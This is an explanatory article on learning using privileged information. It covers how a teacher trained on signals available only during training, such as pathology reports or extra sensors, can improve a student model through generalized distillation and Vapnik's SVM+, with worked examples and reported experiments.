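# Learning using privileged information: how a teacher with training-only signals can improve a student that runs without them

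## What is privileged information, and why is it hard to use?

Learning using privileged information is an area of machine learning that uses data available during training but not when the model runs on new examples. The standard illustration is a biopsy. A hospital wants a program that takes an image of tissue and classifies it as cancerous or healthy. Its archive holds past images with their diagnoses, along with the reports oncologists wrote after inspecting the images. New images arrive without reports, so the program cannot depend on them. The archived reports are privileged information, and the practical question is whether they can still improve the program.

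The example comes from *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015). In *Learning Using Privileged Information*, Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) give a version with a pathologist instead of an oncologist. Their program has to work without the pathologist because surgeons may need an answer during an operation, and consulting a pathologist takes too long.

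Without the reports, this would be ordinary supervised learning. A learner receives examples of an input, x, with the right answer, y, and fits a function from x to y. The aim is generalisation, meaning low error on cases outside the training set, since a model that has merely memorised its training images can classify all of them correctly and still fail on the next patient. In the biopsy case, x is the image (the regular features), y is the recorded diagnosis (the hard label) and z is the oncologist's report (the privileged information). The training data are triples (x, z, y) instead of pairs (x, y), but Vapnik and Izmailov still want the function of x alone that has the lowest probability of a wrong classification.

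### Where it comes from

Very often z is something that happens after the prediction has to be made. Vapnik and Izmailov note that a hospital predicting before an operation how a patient will be three weeks afterwards can draw on old records that include complications during surgery and symptoms in the first week or two. Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues (2021), in *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models*, study the general case, where z is the whole series of measurements between the prediction and the outcome. Online shops have the same problem on a timescale of seconds. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Privileged Features Distillation at Taobao Recommendations*, wanted to estimate the probability that a user who clicks on an item will buy it. The time she spends on the item's page and whether she writes to the seller are strong clues,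 but the shop has to rank its items before she clicks on anything.

In other cases z exists at prediction time but is too slow or impractical to obtain. An early ranking stage at Taobao has to score around 100,000 candidate items within milliseconds. Features that depend on both the user and the item, such as a user's clicks in the item's category over the last 24 hours, would need a separate pass through a neural network for every candidate, so Taobao computes them only for training. *Dynamic Influence-Weighted Distillation for Single-IMU Activity Recognition* (2026) addresses the gap between study volunteers, who will wear motion sensors on many parts of the body, and customers, who will wear perhaps one. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, describe a classifier trained on scans from advanced equipment and then used in the field, where only low-quality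 images are available. For proteins, the regular input is the amino-acid sequence and z is the three-dimensional structure, which is slow and difficult to determine.

People can also produce z on purpose. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012) summarises an early experiment in which the task was to tell handwritten fives from eights in 10-by-10-pixel images, and z was a set of poetic descriptions of the digits. The experimenters turned each description into 21 numbers, including scores for tilting to the right and for "aggressiveness".

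Annotator data are an unusual kind of privileged information because they describe the label, not the input. In *Transfer and Marginalize*, Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) consider the annotator's identity, experience and labelling time. If one annotator answers at random, a model trained with annotator identities can learn to discount that annotator's labels, which it could not pick out from the images alone.

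### Class probabilities and distillation

Most of the methods that use z pass it on through predicted probabilities, so it helps to know how a classifier produces them. The model computes a score $a_k$ for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/T}}$$

T is the temperature, normally 1. With a score of 2 for "cancerous" and 0 for "healthy", the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at T = 1, and 0.62 and 0.38 at T = 4. The higher temperature keeps the same ranking but lowers the confidence.

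Training then needs a measure of how bad a prediction is, usually the cross-entropy loss, $\ell(y, p) = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k$. For a hard label, $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. The prediction of 0.88 gives a loss of 0.13 if the tissue is cancerous and 2.13 if it is healthy. The formula also works when the target is itself a set of probabilities, as in distillation.

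Distillation means training one model to match another's predictions. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to compress a large network, or several networks together, into a small one that takes less computation to run. They first trained the large model (the teacher), then trained the small one (the student) on the teacher's probabilities, known as soft targets, with some weight on the hard labels. Soft targets also carry information about which wrong answers an example resembles. One handwritten 2 may get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while another may get the reverse, so the student learns which 2s look like 3s. Raising the softmax temperature makes such tiny probabilities large enough to influence training.

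On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the plain way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at T = 20. The improvement is impressive, but the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the large network was trained with strong regularisation (techniques that discourage memorising) and shifted copies of the images, while the small network trained on its own had neither.

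In Hinton's setting, the teacher and student receive the same input x. The teacher is better because it is bigger, and a student with enough capacity could in principle compute everything the teacher computes. A teacher with privileged information is better because it also receives something the student doesn't, such as the oncologist's report, and no amount of capacity will let the student recover that report.

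### A formal definition and what it leaves open

Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank*, use a definition from information theory. A feature z that exists in training but not in use is privileged if and only if

$$I(y; z \mid x) = H(y \mid x) - H(y \mid x, z) > 0.$$

The conditional entropy H(y | x) is the average uncertainty about y that remains once x is known. The conditional mutual information I(y; z | x) is the amount by which also knowing z reduces that uncertainty. In words, z has to provide information about the answer that x does not.

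As a hypothetical example, suppose a group of biopsy images look alike, and half of them show cancerous tissue. Given the image alone, the uncertainty about the diagnosis is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. Suppose also that the oncologist who wrote the reports knew each patient's history, and that the reports divide the group into two halves, one with a 90% rate of cancer and the other with 10%. The remaining uncertainty is then about 0.47 bits, so for these images the report provides about 0.53 bits of information about the diagnosis.

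Now consider the student, which sees only the image. Every image in the group looks the same to it, and the best it can do is to predict 50%. Collier and colleagues prove the general version: of all predictions that depend on x alone, the one closest on average to those of an ideal model with z is p(y | x), which is that model's prediction averaged over the values z might take,

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)\, dz.$$

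Averaging 90% and 10% gives 50%, which loses all 0.53 bits. A sufficiently flexible model trained only on images and diagnoses will also learn p(y | x) if it gets enough examples. So z cannot raise the limit on what the student can achieve, and can only help it get closer to that limit with the available data.

*PAST* (2026) proves with a small example that distillation can lose all of the teacher's advantage. The task is to write a string of identical bits. The student chooses each bit at random, with 0 and 1 equally likely, so it writes a correct ten-bit string once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher's privileged information is the last bit of a string the student has already written. The teacher repeats that bit at every position, so it always succeeds. The student writes from left to right and can't see the last bit in advance. Because that bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the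 teacher's predictions average to one half at every position. The student already predicts one half, so distillation changes nothing.

A student can also gain from z that doesn't meet the definition. If the oncologist wrote the report from the image alone, z holds no information about y beyond what is in x, and I(y; z | x) is exactly zero. The report could still help a learner that has few examples, because it indicates which aspects of the image matter. Lopez-Paz and colleagues ran a simulation in which z gave each example's position relative to the true boundary between the classes, which anyone who knew the boundary could have worked out from x. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) reports that with 200 training examples, accuracy was 88% for a model without z and 95% for a student that learned from a teacher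 with it. Conditional mutual information therefore measures how much a model could gain from having z when it runs, but not how much a student gains from a teacher that had z.

### Why the obvious approaches fail

The most direct idea is to train a model on the image and the report together. It will probably be more accurate, but it can't be used on new patients because they have no report. One could try filling in the missing z. For linear regression, Collier and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a model that trains with z and then replaces it with its average given x has lower expected error than one that ignores z throughout. Their analysis assumes that this average is known, which it usually is not. In general, filling in z means computing the integral above, which requires p(z | x), the distribution of reports that an image might have received. Learning to generate plausible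 pathology reports is itself hard, and averaging over a hundred sampled reports would take about a hundred times as much computation per prediction. Drawing reports at random from the archive avoids having to generate them, but assumes that the report is unrelated to the image.

A second idea is to predict z from x and use the prediction as an extra input. Lopez-Paz and colleagues reject this with the biopsy example, since writing the report is plausibly harder than telling cancerous tissue from healthy. Xu and colleagues object on similar grounds to multi-task learning, in which one model learns to predict both y and z. The extra tasks may be harder than the original one and can hurt performance on it, and with dozens of privileged features somebody has to balance dozens of tasks. If z is statistically independent of x, then, as Yang and colleagues point out, nothing about z can be learned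 from x, and using it as an additional target does not help.

These attempts all try to give the model z, or a substitute for it, at the time of use. Researchers have instead pursued approaches that use z only during training, where it can affect what the model learns from each example. Vapnik's original method used z to estimate how difficult each training example is, and Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed distillation from a teacher that sees z.

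### What to compare a student with

Suppose a student trained with the help of reports classifies 88% of new images correctly. To judge that figure, we need a no-privilege baseline, which is the same architecture trained on x and y alone. If the baseline reaches 85%, the whole procedure has gained three percentage points.

The reports may not account for all three points, because distillation can help even when the teacher knows nothing extra. The control for this is self-distillation, where the teacher has the same architecture and inputs as the student. If a self-distilled model reaches 87%, soft targets account for two of the points and the reports for one. Yang and colleagues include self-distillation in their experiments for this reason, and a paper that omits it does not show whether z had any effect.

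Another useful comparison is a model that keeps z at test time. The hospital can't use such a model, but its performance indicates how much there was to gain. In *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) build their theory on these two endpoints, a model that never has z and one that always has it. They call the gap between them the potential of the privileged information, and they treat its realization, whether a student without z actually does better than the baseline, as a separate question. As long as the student's error falls between the two endpoints, a large gain requires a wide gap, but a wide gap doesn't guarantee a large gain. Provodin and colleagues make the same distinction in practical terms, noting that it is easy to check on a given dataset that z makes a model more accurate, but hard to establish that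 the knowledge transfers to a model without it.

The student can outperform a model that keeps the privileged information z. *PULSE* (2025) trains a student to recognise emotional states from body sensors without the skin-conductance sensor. Each test was on one person, after training on the others. The student beat the model that kept every sensor on 11 of 13 people and practically tied with it on the other two. On one person the full-sensor model scored 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the student never scored below 0.82 on anyone. The paper attributes this to the full-sensor model fitting quirks in the skin signals of the people it trained on, which did not carry over to new people. A model that keeps z also has to generalise from limited data, so its score is only an estimate of how much z can help, and sometimes a poor one.

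## How does a teacher with extra information train a student that lacks it?

Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed generalized distillation, in which the student learns about z only through a teacher model's predictions. For the biopsy archive, the teacher learns to diagnose from the oncologists' reports. The student then learns to predict the probability of cancer from the images, using both the recorded diagnoses and the teacher's probabilities as targets, and never has to reproduce a report.

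### The three steps

Write σ for the softmax function, ℓ for the cross-entropy loss and n for the number of training examples.

1. Fit the teacher $f_t$ on the privileged information and the hard labels, by minimising the average of $\ell(y_i, \sigma(f(z_i)))$.
2. Compute a soft target for every training example, $s_i = \sigma(f_t(z_i)/T)$.
3. Fit the student $f_s$ on the regular features, by minimising

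$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y_i, \sigma(f(x_i))\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(s_i, \sigma(f(x_i))\big)\Big].$$

The hospital can then discard the teacher and the reports. At λ = 0 the student trains on images and diagnoses alone, which is the no-privilege baseline, and at λ = 1 it only imitates the teacher. The procedure doesn't depend on the type of model, so the teacher could be a small linear classifier and the student a deep network. *Detection under Privileged Information* (Celik, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) applied the same steps to security software, where z can be the evidence investigators collect after a break-in and x is what a detector can observe during an attack.

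When the teacher is very confident, its soft target at temperature T = 1 is nearly identical to the hard label. Zheng and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching*, observe that distilling on such examples achieves almost nothing. Raising T, as in ordinary distillation, gives the student something to learn from.

The teacher and student can also train at the same time. At Taobao, Xu and colleagues trained both models together on the same stream of data because they found it impractical to wait for a finished teacher. They kept λ at 0 at first, since a half-trained teacher could slow the student down. They also stopped the distillation loss from changing the teacher, which would otherwise adapt to the student and get worse.

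### The student's target is a blend

Suppose an image's recorded diagnosis is "cancerous", and the teacher, using the report, gives the same scores as in the earlier softmax example, 2 for cancerous and 0 for healthy. The probabilities were 0.88 and 0.12 at T = 1, and at T = 2 they are 0.73 and 0.27. If the student currently predicts 0.6 and 0.4, its loss on the hard label is −log 0.6 = 0.51, and its loss on the soft target at T = 2 is −(0.73 log 0.6 + 0.27 log 0.4) = 0.62. With λ = 0.5, the student's total loss is the average of the two, 0.57.

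A single cross-entropy gives the same number. The average of the two targets, (1, 0) and (0.73, 0.27), is (0.865, 0.135). The loss of the student's prediction against this average is −(0.865 log 0.6 + 0.135 log 0.4), which is again 0.57.

This works for any prediction, because cross-entropy is linear in its target. Writing p for the student's probabilities,

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(y,p) + \lambda\,\ell(s,p) = -\sum_k \big[(1-\lambda)y_k + \lambda s_k\big]\log p_k = \ell\big((1-\lambda)y + \lambda s,\; p\big).$$

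The third step is therefore ordinary supervised training with edited labels. With the hard label alone, the loss on this image keeps falling as the student's predicted probability of cancer approaches 1, whereas with the blended target it is lowest at 0.87.

The value of λ also determines which class the target favors when the teacher and the label disagree. If the recorded diagnosis were "healthy" and the teacher's scores stayed the same, the target would be 0.37 for cancerous and 0.63 for healthy, so it would still favor the label. With two classes, the target never favors the other class as long as λ is at most 0.5. At λ = 0.8, the target for cancerous would be 0.58, and the student would be learning the opposite of the recorded diagnosis. That is useful if the record is wrong but harmful if the teacher is wrong.

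Label smoothing is a common technique that moves a little probability from the true class to all the others. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2020) uses the identity to point out that this is distillation from a teacher that predicts every class equally. Label smoothing often improves accuracy, even though such a teacher's predictions contain no information about the input.

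### When the blend fails

The proof needs the same p in both terms. Hinton and colleagues break this condition, because they also divide the student's scores by T when comparing it with the soft target. In the notation used here, with $p_T$ for the student's softened probabilities, their loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(y, p) + \lambda T^2\, \ell(s, p_T).$$

The two logarithms now apply to different distributions, so no averaging of the targets will merge them unless T = 1.

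The factor T² compensates for the smaller gradients that result from softening the student. The gradient of $\ell(s, p_T)$ with respect to the student's score for class k is $(p_{T,k} - s_k)/T$. At high temperatures both distributions approach uniform, so the difference $p_{T,k} - s_k$ also shrinks in proportion to 1/T, and the whole gradient shrinks as 1/T². Without the correction, doubling a high temperature would cut the teacher's influence to about a quarter, even with λ unchanged. In the loss of Lopez-Paz and colleagues, the gradient is $p_k - s_k$, which has no factor of 1/T to correct.

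The two versions train students towards different predictions. In the biopsy example, with T = 2 and λ = 0.5, Hinton's loss is lowest when the student gives cancerous a probability of 0.92, compared with 0.87 in the version of Lopez-Paz and colleagues. The difference is larger at λ = 1. With Hinton's loss, a student that matches the teacher's softened probabilities at T = 2 has the same gap between its scores as the teacher, so it predicts 0.88 when it runs at T = 1, like the original teacher. In their version, the student still predicts the softened 0.73 when it runs.

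Zheng and Yang worked out the exact relation. Let D(s‖p) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus the part that depends only on the target. Then

$$D(s\,\|\,p) = T\,D(s\,\|\,p_T) - (T-1)\,H_{1/T}(p) + (T-1)\,H(s).$$

H(s) is the entropy of the soft target, which doesn't change as the student trains. $H_{1/T}(p)$ is the Rényi entropy of the student's prediction, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. Softening only the teacher therefore amounts to Hinton's loss plus a bonus for less confident predictions. The same λ also gives the soft targets a different weight in the two losses. By this formula, λ = 0.5 at T = 2 in the loss of Lopez-Paz and colleagues corresponds to λ = 1/3 in Hinton's, with the bonus added.

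Zheng and Yang report that softening only the teacher improves generalisation on image classification, though they note that earlier results on accuracy were mixed. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) reports that softening only the teacher can make the student's probabilities significantly better calibrated, meaning closer to the actual frequencies. These results come from ordinary distillation without z.

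Both versions are still in use, and *Temperature-Adaptive Transformed Teacher Matching* (Aizawa and Hayashi, 2026) describes the choice of where to apply the temperature as historically ambiguous. Papers also differ in which term gets the weight. *Knowledge distillation across teacher architectures for compact diabetic retinopathy grading* (2026) uses Hinton's loss with a weight of 0.3 on the hard labels, which is λ = 0.7 here. A reported teacher weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which loss it belongs to.

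### Should the teacher also see x?

In the original procedure, the teacher sees only z. At Taobao, Xu and colleagues gave the teacher both x and z, which they called privileged features distillation. Their example is the time a user spends on an item's page. People spend longer looking at expensive items but seldom buy them, so a teacher that sees the time without the price will overestimate how likely people are to buy these items.

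An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose half of all clicks go to cheap items and half to expensive ones. Visits are long for 20% of clicks on cheap items and 80% of clicks on expensive ones. Users buy a cheap item after 50% of long visits and 10% of short ones, and an expensive item after 10% of long visits and none of the short ones. Overall, 18% of long visits and 8% of short visits lead to a purchase, so visit length helps predict purchases, and a z-only teacher can learn only those two rates.

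The student sees only the price. With T = 1 and plenty of data, it learns the average of its targets for each price:

| | Cheap item | Expensive item |
|---|---|---|
| True purchase rate | 18% | 8% |
| Student of an x-and-z teacher, λ = 1 | 18% | 8% |
| Student of a z-only teacher, λ = 1 | 10% | 16% |
| Student of a z-only teacher, λ = 0.5 | 14% | 12% |

The z-only teacher reverses the ranking because clicks on expensive items usually come with long visits and so usually receive the higher soft target. At λ = 0.5, the hard labels restore the right order by a small margin.

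The x-and-z teacher avoids this because its predictions average, for each x, to the right answer: that is the integral for p(y | x) from the previous section. The z-only teacher's predictions average to

$$\int p(y \mid z)\,p(z \mid x)\,dz,$$

which is generally something else. If z is independent of x, this integral is the same for every x, and the soft targets contain nothing the student could learn about differences between inputs. Yang and colleagues make the same point, describing such a teacher's predictions as pure noise from the student's side. A high temperature can distort the averages of either teacher, since a predicted purchase rate of 10% becomes 25% at T = 2 while 50% stays at 50%.

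A z-only teacher loses nothing when z already contains everything in x that bears on the answer. In the simulation where z was each example's position relative to the true boundary, z was a single number and x had 50 features. Giving the teacher those features as well would only have made it more likely to overfit the 200 examples. Lopez-Paz and colleagues make a similar argument about the biopsy reports. Medical reports are much more specialised than images, which can depict buildings and animals as well as tissue, so a simple teacher can learn from a small number of reports. But a z-only teacher can't use anything visible in the image that the oncologist leaves out of the report.

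For an online shop with plenty of examples, where z is a handful of clues about a user, a teacher that takes both x and z looks safer than one that takes only z. It also produced the better student on all three public ranking datasets that Yang and colleagues tried. Papers use the term "generalized distillation" inconsistently. Provodin and colleagues use it for a teacher that takes both x and z, while Yang and colleagues reserve it for one that takes only z.

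Either teacher has a problem when z is missing for many examples. *HME-PFD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes advertising data at Meta in which fewer than half of the examples may have a given privileged feature, and some may have none. The teacher's soft targets are then informative for some examples and weak for others, but a single λ weights them all equally. The student in *HME-PFD* has a shared body with two outputs. One learns from the hard labels and is the only one deployed. The other learns from the teacher and consists of several small networks, and z determines which one handles each example. The blended target fails here for a different reason, because the hard and soft targets train separate outputs. The teacher's mistakes can affect the deployed output only through the shared body.

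### Examples without labels

The teacher needs z, and perhaps x, to make a prediction, but not y. Once it has learned from the labelled examples, it can provide soft targets for unlabelled ones too. At each step, Lopez-Paz and colleagues use every example that has the data the step requires. A biopsy with a report but no recorded diagnosis can't help fit the teacher but can still help train the student. A biopsy with a diagnosis but no report can train the student on its hard label.

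Yang and colleagues write the student's loss for this case as a sum over two sets:

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{\text{labelled}} \ell\big(y_i, \sigma(f(x_i))\big) + \lambda \sum_{\text{all}} \ell\big(s_i, \sigma(f(x_i))\big).$$

A labelled example keeps its blended target, while an unlabelled one has only the soft target, with weight λ. The motivation for this method is search logs, most of which record no user interaction. Counting every item in such a log as a rejection would be a guess, so the method treats these logs as unlabelled. If a log contains a click, the unclicked items can count as negatives.

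Because the formula above sums over examples, the labels carry less weight relative to the teacher when there are fewer labels than soft targets. Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with the clean pictures as z and noisy copies as x. They had labels for 300 images, and the teacher provided soft targets for all 50,000. With λ = 0.5, the hard labels would carry about 0.6% of the total weight. They suspect that the student did worse at some temperatures because labelled and unlabelled data were poorly weighted.

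Soft targets for all 50,000 images improved the student significantly over training on the 300 labelled images alone, while distillation on just those 300 didn't help. The gain may not come from z, because a teacher that saw only the noisy copies could also have labelled the other images, though less accurately. Provodin and colleagues raise this objection to the theory of Yang and colleagues, attributing most of the benefit there to the unlabelled data. They calculate that without unlabelled data, distillation slightly increases the variance of the student's estimates.

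### One method or two?

Lopez-Paz and colleagues presented their three-step procedure as a way to unify distillation and Vapnik's learning using privileged information. If the teacher's input z is the same as the student's input x and the teacher is much more flexible than the student, the procedure becomes ordinary distillation. If z is a richer description of the example and the student is more flexible than the teacher, the procedure fits Vapnik's setting, where a simple teacher can learn quickly from a few good explanations.

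The claim is true of the recipe but only roughly true of the methods it unites. Hinton and colleagues also soften the student's outputs, so setting z = x gives their loss only at T = 1. Vapnik's own algorithms, which the next section describes, don't train on a teacher's class probabilities. A teacher that sees both x and z fits the three steps if the pair (x, z) counts as its input, but it matches neither special case, because it need not be simpler or more flexible than the student. Yang and colleagues note that the theory from Lopez-Paz and colleagues doesn't match this design, because it assumes a much simpler teacher.

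Some later authors stress the differences instead. *Enhancing Object Detection with Privileged Information* (2026) calls the two approaches fundamentally different because their purposes differ, but the same loss can serve both. In an experiment, the source of the teacher's advantage matters more than this difference in purpose. *Learning to Track from Privileged Target Appearances* (2026), which follows objects through video, gives the teacher and the student the same architecture and capacity, so the teacher's advantage has to come from the extra pictures of the target that it receives. At Taobao, Xu and colleagues also tried a teacher that had both z and a more complex network. This improved the student further, but comparing that student with the no-privilege baseline can't separate the effect of z from that of the more complex network.

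## What did Vapnik's original method do?

Vapnik first described the idea in 2006, in the afterword to the second edition of a book on statistical estimation, and called it learning using hidden information. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A New Learning Paradigm*, gave it its present name and developed the SVM+ algorithm. In their account, the teacher is whoever supplies z, such as the pathologist, rather than a model. SVM+ uses z to estimate how hard each training example is for the student.

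### Slack in a support vector machine

SVM+ extends the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a boundary that stays as far as possible from the training examples. The label y is +1 for cancerous images and −1 for healthy ones. The model classifies an image by the sign of its score, f(x) = w·x + b. Under the training constraints, cancerous images should score at least 1 and healthy ones at most −1. The strip between these two values is the margin. Its width is 2/‖w‖, so a small w means a wide margin.

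Real data rarely allow this for every image. The slack ξ of an image is the amount by which it falls short, max(0, 1 − y f(x)). A cancerous image with a score of 2 has no slack. If it scores 0.4, it is on the right side of the boundary but inside the margin, and its slack is 0.6. If it scores −1, the model has misclassified it, and its slack is 2. The SVM minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1-\xi_i,\;\; \xi_i\ge 0,$$

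where C is the price of a unit of slack.

To draw curved boundaries, an SVM replaces the product w·x with a kernel K(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The score becomes $f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i y_i K(x_i,x)+b$, where $\alpha_i$ is the influence of training example i. It can't exceed C, and it is zero for examples that are on the correct side of the margin and not on its edge.

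### Fast and slow learning

Statistical learning theory gives different guarantees for data that a model can fit perfectly and data that it can't. Both depend on the VC dimension h, which measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, h is three. If some model in the class fits the n training examples without a mistake, its error on new cases is at most of order h/n. If none does, the error on new cases can exceed the training error by an amount of order √(h/n).

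If we ignore constants and take h = 1, reducing the bound to 0.001 takes 1,000 examples at the fast rate and a million at the slow rate. Halving the bound from there takes twice as many examples at the fast rate and four times as many at the slow rate.

Vapnik and Izmailov guess that the slacks explain the difference. When the classes overlap, an SVM has to estimate a slack for each example as well as w and b, so it always has more unknowns than examples. To test the guess, they consider an oracle that supplies the slacks of the best possible rule. The learner then has to estimate only w and b, and its error approaches that of the best rule at the fast rate, even though the classes overlap.

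### SVM+

No real teacher knows the slacks. SVM+ assumes instead that they are a simple function of z, namely v·z + d, and learns this function together with the boundary. It minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|v\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v\cdot z_i+d)$$

subject to

$$y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1-(v\cdot z_i+d),\qquad v\cdot z_i+d\ge 0.$$

The first term keeps the margin wide, as before. The second keeps the slack function simple, and γ sets how strongly. The third penalizes the total slack. The first constraint links the two functions by letting an image fall short of the margin by no more than the slack computed from its report. After training, a hospital would keep w and b and discard v and d. The slack function can also have its own kernel, and Gavrilov counts four settings to tune, compared with two for an SVM.

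Suppose the archive holds 200 images, and z is 0 for the 100 with a clear report and 1 for the 100 where the pathologist was unsure. An ordinary SVM estimates 200 slacks, while SVM+ estimates only two, d for the clear images and v + d for the unclear ones. If one clear image falls short of the margin by 0.1, the penalty in an ordinary SVM rises by 0.1C. In SVM+ the slack of all 100 clear images has to rise, which adds 10C, so SVM+ will move the boundary much further to bring that image up to the margin. Once the unclear image that falls furthest short has set the slack for its group, the other unclear images can fall short by up to the same amount with no added penalty.

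The z that suits SVM+ can be quite different from the z that suits distillation. A note that a slide was out of focus contains no information about cancer, so a teacher that sees only the note can't make useful predictions. The same note could be ideal for SVM+, because it identifies the images on which even the best student would struggle.

One weakness of SVM+ is that if a clerk recorded the wrong diagnosis for a clear image, the method will distort the boundary to fit it. Vapnik and Izmailov's later version gives each example an additional slack of its own, penalized at (1 + Δ)C per unit. With Δ = 0 this version is an ordinary SVM, and with Δ infinite it is the original SVM+.

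### When the fast rate holds

The oracle result doesn't automatically carry over to SVM+, which has to learn the slack function from data. In the lecture slides *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher*, Vapnik bounds the student's error by the sum of two quantities. The first shrinks at the fast rate and depends on the combined flexibility of the boundary and the slack function. The second is the probability that the learned slack exceeds 1, which is when an example can end up on the wrong side of the boundary. Vapnik and Izmailov acknowledge that in standard situations SVM+ learns the slack function at the slow rate, and they call it a "guess" that a good teacher can choose z to avoid this.

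Pechyony and Vapnik, in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (2010), worked out conditions under which the fast rate holds. They analysed Privileged ERM, a simplified relative of SVM+, and left SVM+ itself to future work. Their most demanding condition is that some function in the class of slack functions reproduces the loss of the best student on every example that can occur. In the biopsy case, the report and the diagnosis would have to determine the best image classifier's exact loss on each image. If no such function exists, the bound still falls at the fast rate, but towards the error of the best available slack function, which may be higher than that of the best student.

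Learning the boundary and the slack function together also has to be an easy problem. Ordinary learning is slow when two very different rules have almost the same error, because it takes many examples to tell them apart. Pechyony and Vapnik construct a case with four possible inputs, where the best rule has an error of 1/4 − 2ε and a quite different rule has 1/4 + ε. With ε = 0.001, these are 24.8% and 25.1%, and the fast guarantee for ordinary learning begins only at about 56,000 examples. They choose z so that any slack function compatible with the worse rule has an error of at least one half, which makes that rule easy to reject. With this z, the fast guarantee begins at 12 examples. But they designed z by hand with full knowledge of both rules, and a pathologist's reports may not resemble it.

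Pechyony and Vapnik claimed that the VC dimension of the joint problem is the sum of the dimensions for the student and the slack function. Sharoni and Sabato later disproved this with a counterexample in which two classes of dimension 1 combine into a problem of dimension 3. Their corrected bound is still proportional to the sum, so the mistake affects only the constants.

Their other, more damaging result concerns a binary version in which the slack function marks the training examples to ignore. For large problems, the worst-case guarantee with z can be better than the one without it only if the VC dimension of the slack functions is at most about 2.25 times that of the student's class. This is because choosing which examples to ignore is also a learning problem, and a flexible enough function can mark any misclassified example as one to ignore. The limit is a problem for the most natural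 applications, where z is a detailed scan and x a poor one. It applies only to worst-case guarantees, so SVM+ could still help on a particular dataset.

### An experiment on proteins

Vapnik's slides report an experiment on proteins, in which x was the amino-acid sequence, z was the three-dimensional structure, and the task was to tell two superfamilies (groups of related proteins) apart. Over 77 such pairs, SVM+ did no better than an SVM on 11. On 39 of them it cut the error rate by a factor of at least 1.6, and on nine of those by a factor of five or more. These four pairs show the range, with error rates in percent:

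| Superfamily pair | SVM on x | SVM+ | SVM on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| b.30.5 and b.80.1 | 43.3 | 6.7 | 0 |
| c.55.1 and c.55.3 | 45.1 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| b.18.1 and c.55.3 | 38.1 | 36.6 | 0 |
| b.18.1 and c.55.1 | 36.2 | 36.2 | 0 |

The last two rows show that a z that determines the answer may still not help the student. The zeros are less surprising than they look because, as Gavrilov notes, human experts build the protein hierarchy from the three-dimensional structures, so z comes close to defining y. This is unusually favourable for a model that sees z, but the theory behind SVM+ requires z to predict where a sequence classifier fails.

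### Transferring pieces of a rule

The second mechanism in Vapnik and Izmailov's paper does train a model on z. It then carries parts of that model over to x:

1. Train an SVM on the pairs (z, y). Its score is a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each influential training example.
2. Approximate this sum with a few terms, $f^*(z)\approx\sum_{k=1}^{m}\beta_k K^*(u_k,z)+b^*$. Each $u_k$ is a reference point in the space of z, and each kernel value $K^*(u_k,z)$ is a fragment of the rule.
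3. For each k, fit a regression that predicts the fragment $K^*(u_k,z_i)$ from $x_i$. Call the result $\phi_k(x)$.
4. Use $\sum_k\beta_k\phi_k(x)+b^*$ as the student. If the regressions are inaccurate, train a new classifier on the features $\phi_k(x)$ and the hard labels instead.

Step 2 is difficult for most kernels but has an exact solution for the quadratic kernel $(u\cdot z)^2$. The reference points are eigenvectors of the matrix $\sum_i y_i\alpha_i z_i z_i^{\top}$, and the weights $\beta_k$ are its eigenvalues.

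The student has to predict only the parts of z that the rule uses, which avoids the earlier objection that writing a whole report is harder than making the diagnosis. Vapnik and Izmailov hope that each fragment of the rule is simpler than the whole, so that a less flexible model can learn it from the same n examples. With a linear kernel, the only fragment is the teacher's entire score. They expect no improvement in that case, because predicting the score from x is about as hard as the original problem. Generalized distillation at λ = 1 also has the student fit the teacher's whole output, so on their reasoning it should gain little from a simple linear teacher, though Lopez-Paz and colleagues were more optimistic about such teachers.

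If the regressions are accurate, the student's score in step 4 is the average of f*(z) over the values of z possible given x. The score can therefore be wrong in the same way as the z-only teacher's student was on the shop's expensive items. Retraining on the hard labels can correct some of this error.

Vapnik and Izmailov tested the idea on aerial video, where the task was to decide whether a snapshot of terrain contained a target. A wide-angle, low-resolution camera supplied x, which had 15 features, and a narrow-angle, high-resolution camera supplied z, which had 116. They skipped the compression step and treated the 116 features themselves as the fragments. The student was an SVM that used the 15 original features and the 116 predicted ones. They trained on between 64 and 192 examples and averaged the results over 50 random subsets at each size.

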